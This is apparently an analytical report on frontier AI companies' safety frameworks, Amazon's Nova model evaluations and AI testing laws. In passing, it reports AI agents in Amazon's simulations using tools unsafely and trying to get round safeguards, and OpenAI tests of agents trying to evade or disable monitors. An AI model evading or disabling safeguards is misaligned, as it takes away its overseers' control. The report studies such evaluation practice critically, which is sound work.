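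Microsoft screens models earlier, using tests unrelated to weapons. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) covers six general abilities, such as scientific reasoning, software engineering and tool use. Microsoft screens every model that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to pre-train, and any other model it expects to be at the frontier. It repeats the screening at least every six months and uses only benchmarks that are still hard, on which the best models typically score below 70%.

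Microsoft tests for weapons, cyberattacks and autonomy only in a deeper assessment, which is for models that show "frontier capabilities". It defines these as a significant jump beyond the existing frontier in one general ability, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. A model that equals the best on the market does not qualify. Larkfield's model, which scored 80 when the market leader scored 100, would not qualify either, even if Larkfield had trained it unusually thoroughly in virology. Skipping the deeper assessment would matter most if the market leader already gave dangerous help, since a second model of equal ability would probably give it too. Microsoft concedes that general benchmarks are a stopgap and intends to move to more direct tests of dangerous capabilities.

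The deeper assessment is more specific about elicitation than Amazon's framework. Microsoft's testers must fine-tune the model, improve its prompts and connect it to whatever tools most improve its performance, matching their effort to the resources of the attackers they have in mind. They must also record any doubts about each test's validity. Microsoft then rates each capability low, medium, high or critical. For autonomy, the levels include rough task lengths: a low-risk model manages software tasks that take a person less than an hour, a medium-risk one a few hours' work, and a high-risk one several days' work across a range of tasks. Microsoft may release models rated low or medium under its ordinary rules. Models rated high or critical need more safeguards until the rating falls, and if Microsoft cannot reduce a risk enough, it will pause development and deployment.

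### Meta's test of what a model makes possible

Version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework (Meta, February 2025) starts from catastrophic outcomes rather than capabilities. It lists three outcomes in cybersecurity and three involving chemical or biological weapons. For each, Meta describes one or more threat scenarios, which are essential parts of the path to that outcome. In one scenario, small groups with low or moderate skill consistently carry out complex laboratory work in biology. Meta keeps the full scenarios private, including their steps and the abilities they require.

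A model is at the "critical" level if it would "uniquely enable" one of these scenarios and Meta cannot reduce the risk, in which case Meta stops developing it. A model is at the "high" level if it gives "significant uplift" towards a scenario without enabling it. Meta will not release a model at this level until safeguards have reduced the risk to "moderate".

The word "uniquely" makes the critical level depend on what other companies have released. Meta says a model uniquely enables a scenario if the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If two companies released equally dangerous models, neither would uniquely enable an attack, because attackers could use the other one. Meta could still rate its own model "high" and hold it back. But its uplift studies compare people using the model with people who have existing resources, including existing AI models, so a rival's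 dangerous model would also reduce the uplift measured for Meta's.

Meta can also revise its scenarios after a bad result. When a model appears to reach the critical level, Meta pauses development and investigates whether anything else would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds such a barrier, it adds a new scenario to the framework and reassesses the model, which may drop to "high". Meta has a sensible reason to do this, because a person who can grow a pathogen may still be unable to spread it. But Meta would be changing its standard after seeing a particular model's results, and nobody outside the company has to agree to the change.

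Meta says it has no fixed set of evaluations, though it gives CyberSecEval, a cybersecurity test that it developed and published, as an example. In two footnotes, it adds that the science does not yet support definitive numbers for uplift or for the abilities that would make a scenario possible. Experts deliberate, and senior managers approve the final assessment of uplift. One scenario does include a measurable quantity. It describes the automated discovery and exploitation of software flaws that would take expert teams a month or more to find.

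### The numbers in xAI's and Nvidia's frameworks

xAI attaches numbers to the release decision itself. In an edition dated 30 December 2025, xAI (2025) sets two conditions for deploying a system. The model must answer fewer than one in 20 restricted questions on an internal set of biology and chemistry queries, and it must be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test that compares a model's neutral answers with those it gives under pressure to lie.

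Anyone with the test data could say whether a model had met these conditions. Their weakness is that the answer rate, like the refusal figures OpenAI published for GPT-4, measures safeguards and not capability. A model could contain all the information needed to make a pathogen and still pass because it refused 96 of 100 questions. If its true answer rate is just under 5%, a person who asks ten such questions has about a 40% chance of getting at least one answer, assuming the answers are independent. If the test has only 100 questions, a model that answers four could have a true rate anywhere from about 2% to 10%, so its score would not show that it was below the limit.

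The MASK condition is even looser, since a model that lied in 49% of cases would pass. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called both thresholds near-meaningless and argued that "compliance provides little evidence of safety".

xAI had considered a different kind of number. A draft of 10 February from xAI (2025) lists placeholder limits for benchmark scores, among them 15% on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers practical laboratory skills. Expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, and the best language models of January 2025 scored 35.4%. To stay under 15%, xAI would have had to make its model do much worse than its rivals, presumably by having it refuse. The December edition still includes the virology test among the benchmarks that xAI uses, but without a limit on the score.

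The framework also defines catastrophe numerically. In the 20 August edition, xAI (2025) focused on events that cause more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage. The December edition adopts California's legal definition, which has a casualty threshold of more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. This definition is more exact than Google's phrase "severe scale", but it does not establish which test score would signal that harm.

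Nvidia's document has more arithmetic and less bearing on any release. Simkin, Pope and colleagues (2025), in *Frontier AI Risk Assessment*, state that Nvidia has no frontier models under development. They describe how the company's general method would apply if it did. Nvidia first places each product in one of five classes according to its use, its capabilities and its autonomy. A frontier model would go into the highest, where it needs a detailed risk assessment and the approval of an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee. In the detailed assessment, engineers score each hazard from 1 to 64:

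risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency runs from 1 to 4, and each of the other four factors takes the value 0.5, 1 or 2. A hazard of medium probability (3) that is permanent (2), rapid (1), hard to detect (1) and uniformly distributed (1) scores 3 × 3 × 2 = 18. In the document's example, a model that could spread disinformation starts at 49 and falls to 5 after engineers block toxic prompts, limit the rate of use and add a watermark. The published scale cannot produce a score of 49, since the possible values jump from 48 to 64. The error is minor in an illustrative template, and Simkin and colleagues regard the ranking of risks across models as more informative than any single score. A formula of this kind still requires judgement, because someone has to decide whether a bioweapon hazard has a "low" or "very low" probability, and that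 choice doubles or halves the score.

Microsoft sets its thresholds in words rather than numbers, which it says allows "important flexibility" while methods of assessment are immature. xAI's numbers lend this some support, because a precise limit on the wrong quantity can make a model look safer than it is. But flexibility also has a drawback, because a company uses it when it has a finished model and a commercial reason to release it.

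### What OpenAI and Anthropic specified

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework during 2025, as it had said it would before the Paris summit. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), the newer version has two levels: "High" for capabilities that increase existing routes to severe harm, and "Critical" for those that open up qualitatively new ones. A model that reaches either level gets extra safeguards or is not deployed. Like Amazon and Google, OpenAI first judges what the model can do and then whether the protections are sufficient.

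Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets two thresholds for CBRN weapons, two for AI research and a checkpoint for autonomy. *We read every lab's safety plan so you don't have to* (2025) explains that if the necessary safeguards are not ready when a model comes too close to a threshold, Anthropic is supposed to delay deployment and reduce the risk in the meantime. The summary also notes that Anthropic had not defined the safeguards for ASL-4, one of the higher levels on its protection scale.

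Anthropic also said it was "uncertain how to choose a specific threshold" for CBRN. According to Future of Life Institute, Anthropic keeps a current list of the specific capabilities that would trigger stronger safeguards but shares it only with selected organisations, such as the AI Safety Institute and the Frontier Model Forum. There is a reasonable case for secrecy, since a list of the steps where help matters most would interest anyone trying to build a weapon. A government institute that has the list can also question Anthropic about it, but the public can't. A journalist who reads that a new model is below the threshold has no way to know what the model failed to do.

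### Help with biological weapons, in the companies' own words

The Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) reports that companies are converging on "non-expert uplift" as the threshold for biological risk. The companies share the general idea that a model becomes dangerous when it lets people without specialist training do what only specialists could do before, but they word the threshold in ways that require different measurements.

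| Company | Wording | What a tester would have to measure | Where judgement enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | "material uplift" that lets a non-expert "reliably produce and deploy a CBRN weapon" | How often non-experts succeed with the model, and how often with other public research and tools | "Material"; "reliably"; who counts as a non-expert |
| Google DeepMind | "uplift in reference scenarios resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale" | Success of people with low to medium resources, with the model and without any generative AI; then the likely number and size of attacks | The choice of scenarios; the forecast of attacks; "severe" |
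| Meta | Critical: "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. High: "significant uplift" towards one | Whether the scenario could happen without this model; how much the model improves performance on its steps | "Uniquely"; "significant"; what other models can do |
| Microsoft | High: "meaningful uplift" to a medium-skilled person with a known threat. Critical: "significantly lowers the barriers" for a low-skilled one | Separate results for people with little skill, a scientific education and a doctorate, on known and new threats | "Meaningful"; "significantly" |
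| Nvidia | A hazard, not a threshold: "AI enabling the development and use of weapons of mass destruction" | The frequency, severity and observability of the hazard | The score for each factor; the committee's approval |
| xAI | "an answer rate of less than 1 out of 20 on restricted queries" | The share of restricted questions that the model answers | Which questions to include; what counts as an answer |

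Testers can't ask volunteers to make a pathogen, so they have to use a harmless task that resembles part of the work. Suppose three groups of 100 beginners try to grow a harmless virus. Ten succeed in the first group, which has the internet but no AI; 22 succeed in the second, which has a rival's chatbot already on sale; and 25 succeed in the third, which has the new model.

Google compares the new model with a world without generative AI, so by its standard the uplift is 15 percentage points. Amazon compares a model with "other publicly available research or tools". If the rival's chatbot counts as such a tool, as it seems to, the uplift is only 3 points. Meta would also find 3 points, because its control group has existing AI models. Microsoft considers what a model adds to the tools now available and specifically includes open-weight models, which anyone can download. The experiment is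 irrelevant to xAI's measure, which is whether the model would have answered at all.

Comparing each new model with existing ones allows risk to build up in small steps. If five successive models each raise beginners' success rate by 3 percentage points, none may provide "material uplift" when released, yet 15 more beginners in every 100 succeed with the fifth than with the tools available before the first. Google avoids this problem when it decides whether a model has reached a critical level. At the next stage, however, it may judge the added risk to be probably low because other public models are similarly capable and have weaker safeguards, so a model that crosses the threshold could still be released.

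This type of comparison has some merit because, if attackers can already get the same help elsewhere, withholding one more model protects few people and denies its benefits to everyone else. But every company can make this argument by pointing to the others, and the company that releases the first dangerous model lowers the measured uplift of the models that follow.

Small groups make the problem worse. With 100 people in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 3-point difference runs from about −9 to 15 points, so the result is compatible with no uplift and with a large one. A tester would need about 3,100 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 22% and 25%. The 15-point difference is easier to detect, and its interval runs from about 5 to 25 points. But the experiment still does not show whether 15 points is "material", or whether a 25% success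 rate counts as producing a weapon "reliably".

Google's wording also requires an estimate of expected harm, which no test of the model can supply. Expected harm depends on how many people try, how likely each is to succeed and how many people a success would kill. Suppose 50 groups attempt an attack over some period, the model raises each group's chance of success from 0.1% to 0.2%, and one successful attack would kill 10,000 people. The additional expected harm is 50 × 0.001 × 10,000 = 500 deaths. If only five groups try, it is 50 deaths. An uplift study may help to estimate the change in success rates, but estimates of the number of groups and the deaths per attack come from intelligence reports, historical cases and guesswork. The Frontier Model Forum says that thresholds based on likelihood and severity measure risk directly but are hard to apply reliably because forecasts of future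 risk are uncertain. Google acknowledges that its assessments "will often involve some level of subjective analysis".

Microsoft's wording is the easiest to turn into an experiment. It describes people by their education ("PhD level education in related fields" or "STEM education"), so a tester knows roughly whom to recruit, and it separates known threats from new ones, which narrows the task. A model is at medium risk, and may go on sale, if it gives an expert "some assistance" with a known threat. It is at high risk if it gives a scientifically trained non-expert "meaningful uplift" with the same threat. Most useful laboratory advice would help both, so the tester would still have trouble choosing a risk level. Meta's critical level is the hardest to test because it depends on what would happen without the model. An experiment can show that beginners fail without the model today, but it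 can't show that they would still fail next month if they used a competitor's model.

The frameworks' wording still settles extreme cases. If a study found that 90 of 100 beginners succeeded with the new model and 10 without AI, Amazon's managers would struggle to call the uplift immaterial. But the companies decide how to judge intermediate results, and a model that is becoming dangerous is likely to produce those first. In a wider comparison of 12 frameworks, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) also found many aspects missing or under-specified.

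### The ten questions by company

In the table, "not stated" means that the company gives no answer in its framework. "Judgement" means that the company addresses the question but leaves the answer to its staff in each case. Nvidia is not included because its document is a general method for sorting products, and the company had no frontier model to test.

| Question | Amazon | Google | Meta | Microsoft | xAI |
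|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which models | Its frontier models, a term it does not define; later updates: judgement | New frontier models; later versions if "meaningful" new abilities: judgement | Those that match or exceed the most advanced | Over 10²⁶ operations in pre-training, or expected to be at the frontier | Its AI models, such as Grok |
| 2. Which harms | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; automated AI research | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; manipulation; AI research; loss of control, provisionally | Cyberattacks; chemical and biological weapons | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; autonomy | CBRN weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control |
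| 3. Which tests | Types named; choice of tests: judgement | Early-warning tests, not named | One example named; otherwise judgement | Six general abilities, then deeper tests; none named | Several benchmarks named; xAI may replace them |
| 4. How much elicitation | "Maximal"; methods not stated | "Appropriate" tools and scaffolding: judgement | Tools that an attacker might use: judgement | Fine-tuning, prompting and tools, matched to attackers' resources: judgement | Not stated |
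| 5. What is too dangerous | Thresholds in words; "material": judgement | Levels in words; alert values not stated | Levels in words; "significant": judgement | Four levels in words; "meaningful": judgement | 1 in 20 restricted questions answered; dishonest half the time on MASK |
| 6. What follows | No deployment until safeguards are "appropriate": judgement | Safety case before release; adequacy: judgement | Stop development (critical); no release (high) | More safeguards; failing that, a pause in development and deployment | The system does not meet the conditions for deployment |
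| 7. Who tests | Amazon, with outside red-teamers; their role: judgement | Google; outsiders "where appropriate": judgement | Meta; outsiders "where appropriate": judgement | Microsoft; outsiders "as appropriate": judgement | xAI, with some outside assessments; wider access: judgement |
| 8. When | During training and before deployment; internal deployment not stated | Before first external release; large internal deployments for AI research risks only | Throughout development, including models for internal use | During and after pre-training, before deployment, then every six months; internal deployment not stated | Conditions apply at deployment |
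| 9. What is public | Information on the evaluation at launch; detail: judgement | Public report not stated; may inform governments | Model cards and papers; content: judgement | Evaluations and risk rating, minus sensitive details: judgement | xAI "may" publish results: judgement |
| 10. Who may change it | Amazon, reviewing at least yearly; who approves not stated | Google, at least yearly, after review by its governance bodies | Meta, even while it is assessing a model | Microsoft, after review by its Chief Responsible AI Officer | xAI, which may change its approach and its benchmarks |

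## What companies disclosed when they released models, 2025 and 2026

Model reports are the main evidence of whether companies ran the tests in their frameworks. Amazon published its first report under its framework in July 2025, for Nova Premier, then its most capable model. In the report, *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier*, seven members of Amazon's responsible-AI team (Krishna, Mehrabi and colleagues, 2025) conclude that the model is "safe for public release". They give enough detail for a reader to see how they reached that conclusion in each of the framework's three risk areas.

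### Nova Premier's weapons tests

Amazon began by testing Nova Premier on sets of questions. WMDP, short for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, is a public set of multiple-choice questions on subjects such as handling pathogens and making toxins. The model correctly answered 84% of the 1,273 biology questions and 66% of the 408 chemistry questions. It scored 48% on ProtocolQA, which has 108 questions that each contain a laboratory procedure with one error to correct. It scored 23% on BioLP-bench, where a model has to find mistakes in laboratory protocols and explain them in its own words.

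On the last two tests, the model did much better than its predecessor, Nova Pro, which scored 34% and 10%. Krishna and colleagues write that the ProtocolQA gain cut errors in the order of steps by roughly one-third. In the published scores, wrong answers of all kinds fell from 66% to 52%, a drop of about a fifth. The gain is uncertain because the test is short. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1 to 27 points for the 14-point difference.

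Amazon does not say what score on any of these exams would have been too high. Krishna and colleagues instead observe that leading models generally score between 40% and 90% on exams of hazardous knowledge, so Nova Premier is in the typical range. This comparison is not evidence that the model is safe, since every model in that range could be dangerous.

Nemesys Insights, an outside firm, then put 120 prompts to the model, half on synthetic biology and half on microbiology and ways of delivering a pathogen. Three experts scored each answer without seeing each other's scores and, presumably, without knowing which model had produced it. The model refused 17% of the prompts, partly deflected another 18% and answered the remaining 78 directly. Experts had marked 44 of those 78 as prompts the model should definitely not answer. Amazon reports this as a "61% false-negative rate" without giving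 the denominator. Since 44 is 61% of 72, the experts had probably marked 72 of the 120 prompts this way.

The direct answers were also good, averaging 8.7 out of 10 for accuracy and 6.6 for completeness. Nemesys concluded that the model routinely showed a capability that is "necessary but not sufficient" to breach Amazon's threshold for biological weapons. Krishna and colleagues do not identify what else the model would have needed. It may have fallen short partly because its answers were incomplete, or because Amazon's threshold requires that a non-expert be able to deploy the weapon as well as produce it.

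More seriously, the exercise could not measure uplift, although Krishna and colleagues list uplift studies among their methods. Nobody attempted a task with the model's help, and no comparison group worked without it. Amazon's threshold depends on how much further the model would take a beginner who already has a search engine, which an expert cannot judge from the accuracy of its answers. Krishna and colleagues call the analysis limited and exploratory, and say that later ones will be more rigorous.

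Amazon's *Independent evaluations demonstrate Nova Premier's safety* is more positive, reporting that the model "comes out on top" in stress tests and red-team exercises, but it does not mention the 44 answers. Both accounts could be accurate, because a model's safeguards can be better than its competitors' and still let through most of the prompts that experts wanted blocked.

### Its cyber tests

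Amazon tested Nova Premier's ability to carry out cyberattacks with public question sets and 40 capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to hack a practice system to find a hidden string of text. Nova Premier did better than Nova Pro on the security questions but solved no more of the challenges. Krishna and colleagues take this as a sign that greater knowledge did not make the model better at real attacks.

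Their own account of the model's attempts makes that inference doubtful. In one challenge, the model planned an attack on a Python program, but Amazon's content filters stopped it before it wrote the final code. In several others, it described the right method but did not finish. Krishna and colleagues suggest that it likely fell short in these because of safety training "rather than a gap in technical knowledge".

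If safety training and filters lowered the solve rate, someone who got past the filters would have a more capable assistant than the score suggests. If the model simply could not finish the challenges, the score is better evidence that it was below the threshold, but safety training did not cause the low score. Amazon could have tested which explanation was right by running the same 40 challenges on a version without filters or refusals. In its framework, Amazon promises to evaluate capabilities and safeguards separately, but this single score reflects both.

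The model also got only one response per item, whereas an attacker can retry, so the solve rate understates the threat.

Amazon's internal security staff did the remaining testing. They tried to get the model to help write malware that evades detection, and they gave it old versions of open-source software to see whether it would find flaws that developers had since patched. They concluded that the model met the framework's requirements. Krishna and colleagues do not report how many attempts the staff made or how many succeeded, and name no outside evaluator for this area.

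### Its AI research tests

The evidence is strongest for automated AI research, mainly because Amazon's threshold is so far above what the model can do. Amazon tested the model on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning tasks that a model attempts on its own. One task was to repair a language model with a deliberately corrupted component. Amazon's model worked out the damaged model's dimensions from error messages but submitted a solution that did not run. METR re-scored the submissions for six tasks by hand and found that each was either non-functional or materially worse than the reference solution. A system that performs this poorly is nowhere near replacing the people who develop frontier models, and a more precise test would hardly change that conclusion.

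Amazon also ran 100 simulations in which several copies of the model worked together or competed towards a research goal. AI judges checked for unsafe use of tools and attempts to get round safeguards. They flagged such behaviour in 56% of the scenarios, compared with 33% for Nova Pro, and in 32.2% of individual agents, compared with 17.4% for Nova Pro.

Krishna and colleagues attribute the near-doubling to Nova Premier's more complex interactions, and add that on review none of the behaviour crossed a critical threshold. This offers limited reassurance, because Amazon's framework has no threshold for this type of misbehaviour, and the company had no rule for handling the increase. Its threshold for AI research concerns whether a model can replace human researchers, so an agent that disables a safeguard does not cross it.

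METR read the simulation logs too and saw no sign of sabotage or strategic deception. But because Amazon's filters had been active, it recommended repeating some of the tests with them disabled, in case the filters had hidden something.

### From the results to "safe for public release"

Krishna and colleagues never compare a score with a limit. In each area they describe the results and then judge that the model is below the threshold, so a reader who disagrees has no numerical limit to cite. They write that the definition of each threshold "is based on results from evaluations", which probably means that the results show whether a model has crossed it. Read literally, it would mean that Amazon set the thresholds using the same kind of tests it used to check whether the model had crossed them.

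Amazon also writes that external reviewers "concur" that the model is safe for public release, but the findings it reports from them are narrower. Nemesys gave a qualified opinion on biological threats, and METR gave one on automated AI research. Amazon calls both firms "independent auditors", but neither seems to have checked whether Amazon followed its framework as a whole. Nemesys worked as an external evaluator, while METR mostly reviewed records of tests that Amazon had run.

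The report came out more than two months after Nova Premier went on sale on 30 April 2025, a date given in systems-analysis.ru's wiki article *Nova (Amazon)*. Amazon may well have finished the tests before the release, as its framework requires, but Krishna and colleagues do not say when they were run. Anyone who wanted to object to the 44 answers could do so only after customers had started using the model.

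Still, these criticisms are possible only because Amazon published the material they rely on. A company that released only a one-page summary with the same conclusion would have avoided them. Amazon's later entry for the OECD's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, where companies describe how they manage AI risks, refers readers to the Nova Premier evaluation for the company's work on severe risks.

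### Nova 2.0 Lite and the radiological finding

Amazon's next evaluation, *Evaluating Nova 2.0 Lite model under Amazon's Frontier Model Safety Framework* (Krishna, Memelli and colleagues, 2026), repeated the earlier exams and added the Virology Capabilities Test, on which expert virologists average 22.1% even with internet access. Amazon ran the model at three levels of reasoning effort and reported the best result, a small improvement in elicitation.

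| Exam | Nova Pro | Nova Premier | Nova 2.0 Lite |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology | 82% | 84% | 82% |
| WMDP, chemistry | 63% | 66% | 71% |
| ProtocolQA | 34% | 48% | 49% |
| BioLP-bench | 11% | 23% | 24% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 15% | 30% | 29% |

In the last row, both newer models beat the experts' average. Amazon disclosed this about Nova Premier only in the report on that model's successor. Larkfield, the invented company, sets the threshold in its full commitment at the experts' average, so it would have held back both models until their safeguards passed a test. Amazon's framework has no such rule. A high score on paper may not amount to "material uplift" for a beginner, but Krishna and colleagues do not make that argument. They give the experts' average only to show how hard the test is.

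The uplift study was a large improvement on the previous year's 120 prompts. Nemesys recruited nearly 800 participants and covered all four types of weapon. It found that the model was below the overall threshold but provided "a meaningful performance uplift in the radiological domain", where it improved the scientific and technical parts of planning an attack. Amazon responded with stronger filters and more monitoring on related topics.

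An outside evaluator found a problem, the company changed its product, and the public heard about it, which is what a testing commitment is supposed to produce. However, Krishna and colleagues do not give the size of the uplift, so a reader cannot tell how a "meaningful" uplift differs from the "material" uplift in Amazon's threshold. Nemesys may have put the model below the threshold because planning an attack better is different from reliably producing and deploying a weapon. Krishna and colleagues also do not report a test of the new filters, so a reader cannot tell whether the filters worked.

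Interpreting the findings for the other three types of weapon requires knowing how many people were in each group, which Amazon did not publish. If Nemesys divided 800 people evenly among the four types, and then evenly between those with the model and those without it, each group would contain 100 people. A study of that size would detect an increase in the success rate from 10% without the model to 25% with it about 80% of the time, but an increase from 10% to 15% only about 20% of the time. "Below the threshold" could therefore mean that the uplift was small, or that the study had too few people to detect it reliably.

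METR's role was again to review evidence that Amazon supplied. In a statement that Krishna and colleagues reproduce, METR says it believes the model does not cross the threshold for automated AI research, and that it bases this view "primarily on evaluation results that Amazon shared with us". Amazon also gave METR information to help rule out severe under-elicitation and to put an upper limit on the time between the model's first internal use and its public release. Both points matter for the ten questions, because Amazon's framework is vague on elicitation and does not mention internal deployment. METR says this information raised its confidence, but the public has only METR's word for that.

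The cyber section has the same ambiguity as in 2025. Amazon added manual testing on Hack The Box, a service that provides practice networks. It also used private challenges with no published solutions, a sensible precaution because a model can otherwise succeed by remembering an answer. The testers first left the model to work alone, then gave it more context where it had failed, and finally worked alongside it. They found no material uplift. On the 40 automated challenges, the model improved on Nova Pro by 7.5%, or three more challenges if the figure is in percentage points.

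Krishna and colleagues still tend to describe failures as good conduct. In one challenge, the model gave the length of a piece of data as four bytes instead of eight, and they write that this mistake "avoided completing the final flag extraction step". They also conclude that the model's abilities "naturally align" with education and defence. The simpler reading is that it could do the easy challenges and not the hard ones, and a more capable successor will lose the protection that this inability provides.

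The table sets out what the two reports contain for each area.

| Model and risk area | Results published | Numerical limit beside them | Outsiders' part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nova Premier, weapons | Exam scores; refusals and expert ratings for 120 biology prompts | None | Nemesys chose the prompts; experts rated the answers |
| Nova Premier, cyber | Knowledge and challenge scores; no figures for the work on malware and software flaws | None | None named |
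| Nova Premier, AI research | Three tasks described; flag rates from 100 simulations | None | METR re-scored six tasks and read simulation logs |
| Nova 2.0 Lite, weapons | Exam scores; conclusions of the uplift study, without effect sizes | None | Nemesys ran the uplift study |
| Nova 2.0 Lite, cyber | Knowledge and challenge scores; summary of manual testing | None | None named |
| Nova 2.0 Lite, AI research | Three tasks described, without scores | None | METR reviewed transcripts and benchmark scores |

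Amazon says that it will publish reports for other models in the family "as they are made generally available", which can be later than their first release to outside users. According to the same wiki article, Nova 2 Pro and Nova 2 Omni were still in preview in mid-2026, with early access for customers of Nova Forge, Amazon's service for training custom models. Those customers are outside users, so the models had already been released by the definition used here, but no report was due. Amazon also regards the Nova 2.0 Lite results as "indicative" of the customised version that powers Nova Act, its tool for automating work in a web browser. Customising a model can change both what it can do and what it refuses, so the results may not apply to that version.

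### Ergo and Gemini 4 Argon

Amazon (2026) introduced its newest model, Ergo, on 1 December 2026 with open weights, so anyone can download and run it. The licence also lets users fine-tune, modify and redistribute it, subject to an acceptable use policy, according to Business Today's *Amazon unveils Ergo, its first open weight AI model*.

Open weights change which test results matter. Amazon dealt with the radiological finding for Nova 2.0 Lite by filtering and monitoring, which it can do because the model runs on its own service. It cannot filter, monitor or recall a copy of Ergo on someone else's computer. A user with modest skill can also train away many refusals, so a refusal rate measured on the original model is close to irrelevant for anyone determined to misuse it. The informative test is a capability evaluation on a version fine-tuned to be as harmful as possible.

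Amazon says it assessed Ergo for harmful content, agent behaviour and privacy, Business Today reports. Its framework covers three different risk areas, which are weapons, cyberattacks and AI research. Amazon's list of assessments does not show whether Ergo went through the framework's tests or, if it did, whether the testers fine-tuned it first.

The launch post shows that Amazon can report test results precisely. It lists Ergo's scores on 12 measures of coding, science and office work beside those of 12 other models, including rivals that beat it. It also marks which scores came from independent leaderboards and which from Amazon's own runs. But in the Nova safety reports, Amazon compared its models only with its own earlier ones. Amazon says it kept some of Ergo's test tasks out of the training data, and believes that these give the most objective measure of performance. The same reasoning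 applies to safety tests, but much of the Nova safety evidence comes from publicly available tests.

On 30 September 2026, Google said it would withhold its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for now and restrict access to it, AFP reported in Digital Journal's *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (2026). Holding back a flagship product costs money, so the decision is better evidence of caution than a press statement. But to connect it with Google's framework, an outsider would need to know which critical capability level was at issue, how close the model came to it, and what would have to change before Google made the model generally available. A company might also restrict a launch for reasons that have little to do with a critical capability level, such as a shortage of computing power.

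### What a good result can show

Even a full report with a limit beside every score would be only as informative as its tests. In a paper dated 13 November 2026, Anthropic criticised single-prompt tests and refusal rates, two of the most common kinds of evidence. Kumari summarises the paper's argument in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*.

A refusal rate is a flawed measure because a model can improve it by refusing more. A model that declines every question about suicide would get a perfect score, although someone in distress may need a kind answer and directions to human help. The same problem arises in biology and cybersecurity, where many questions have both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic therefore wants developers to measure unnecessary refusals alongside harmful answers. Nemesys's ratings of Nova Premier partly addressed this problem,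 because experts had decided beforehand which prompts the model should not answer. That makes the figure of 44 more useful than the 17% refusal rate, which on its own could be too high or too low.

Testing a model with single prompts doesn't show how it behaves as a conversation develops. Anthropic gives the example of a user planning a romance scam who claims to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner. Each question looks harmless on its own, and only the whole exchange reveals the intention to target vulnerable people. To test for this, Anthropic has one AI model play the user and react to the answers of the model being tested. The tested model fails if it gives an inappropriate response at any point.

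The scoring rule greatly affects the reported rate of harmful answers. If a model gives a harmful answer to 2% of prompts, and each turn carries the same independent risk, about 33% of 20-turn conversations will include at least one harmful answer (1 − 0.98²⁰). A company could truthfully report either figure. The rate in real conversations is probably higher, because users adapt to each answer.

Anthropic also warns about test questions that leak into a model's training data. The effect depends on what the test measures. If a model has seen the WMDP questions, its score will overstate its knowledge of hazardous subjects and make it look more dangerous than it is, which errs on the side of caution. If it has seen the prompts of a refusal test, it can learn to refuse those while still answering similar ones, and will look safer than it is.

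Companies increasingly use language models as judges because there are too many transcripts for people to read. Anthropic notes that such judges can overlook harmful information, favour longer answers and prefer models from their own developer. A judge might, for instance, rate a response as safe because it contains a warning, even if harmful instructions follow. Amazon used AI judges for BioLP-bench and for its multi-agent simulations, so both the 23% and the 56% depend partly on the judges' accuracy. Kumari also mentions an Anthropic benchmark from August 2026 in which the tested model agreed with experienced researchers 60% of the time about the quality of safety research proposals. That question is more subjective than whether a reply contains a recipe for a toxin, so the figure is not an error rate for safety tests in general.

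Anthropic also recommends distinguishing observational tests, which record how a model behaves, from causal tests, which establish whether a particular measure changed the behaviour. Amazon observed that Nova Premier did not complete certain attacks and attributed this partly to its safety measures. A causal test would run the same attacks with the measures on and off and compare the results, much as METR had recommended for the simulations. OpenAI has tested one type of safeguard more directly. In work published in October 2026, also described by Kumari, it ran its monitoring systems against recorded and simulated incidents, including attempts by AI agents to evade or disable those systems.

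Anthropic sells models and publishes its own evaluations, so it has an interest in how the industry defines good testing. But the weaknesses it describes would affect its own reports as much as anyone's, and most of them can be checked by experiment. They also imply that a test result showing danger deserves more trust than one showing none. Nemesys's finding that Nova 2.0 Lite helped people plan a radiological attack was informative even though Amazon published no effect size, because weak elicitation or a small sample would tend to hide such an effect. When a test finds no effect, those weaknesses could be the reason, so readers need to know the methods before concluding that the model is safe.

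## What the law requires companies to state about testing

Amazon published its report on Nova Premier in July 2025, more than two months after the model went on sale, and broke no legal deadline. Laws in the European Union, California, New York and Illinois now govern what the largest developers must write down about their tests.

A legislature can set a safety standard itself, as it does with the limit on alcohol in a driver's blood, or it can require each company to write, publish and follow its own. The difference matters when a company's standard is lax. Suppose Larkfield, the invented company, publishes a framework promising to hold back any model that scores above 50% on its virology exam. Its new model scores 40%, about twice the experts' average. The release is legal if the law only requires Larkfield to follow its own framework. But if the law forbids releasing models that pose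 an unacceptable risk, a regulator can object to the 40%, whatever threshold Larkfield chose.

The American state laws mostly require companies to follow their own frameworks. The European rules also let companies set the threshold, but they add duties that a regulator can judge independently.

| | EU AI Act | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties fall on | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ training operations | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations, with revenue over $500 million | Large developers of frontier models |
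| Who sets the danger threshold | The company, under the Commission's supervision | The company | The company |
| Maximum penalty | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Dates | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from August 2026 | In force since January 2026 | In force from January 2027 |

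### California: publish a framework and follow it

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a large developer to publish and follow a framework that describes how it "approaches" ten subjects. These include thresholds for dangerous capabilities, safeguards, the use of third parties to assess risk, and the risks from using its models internally.

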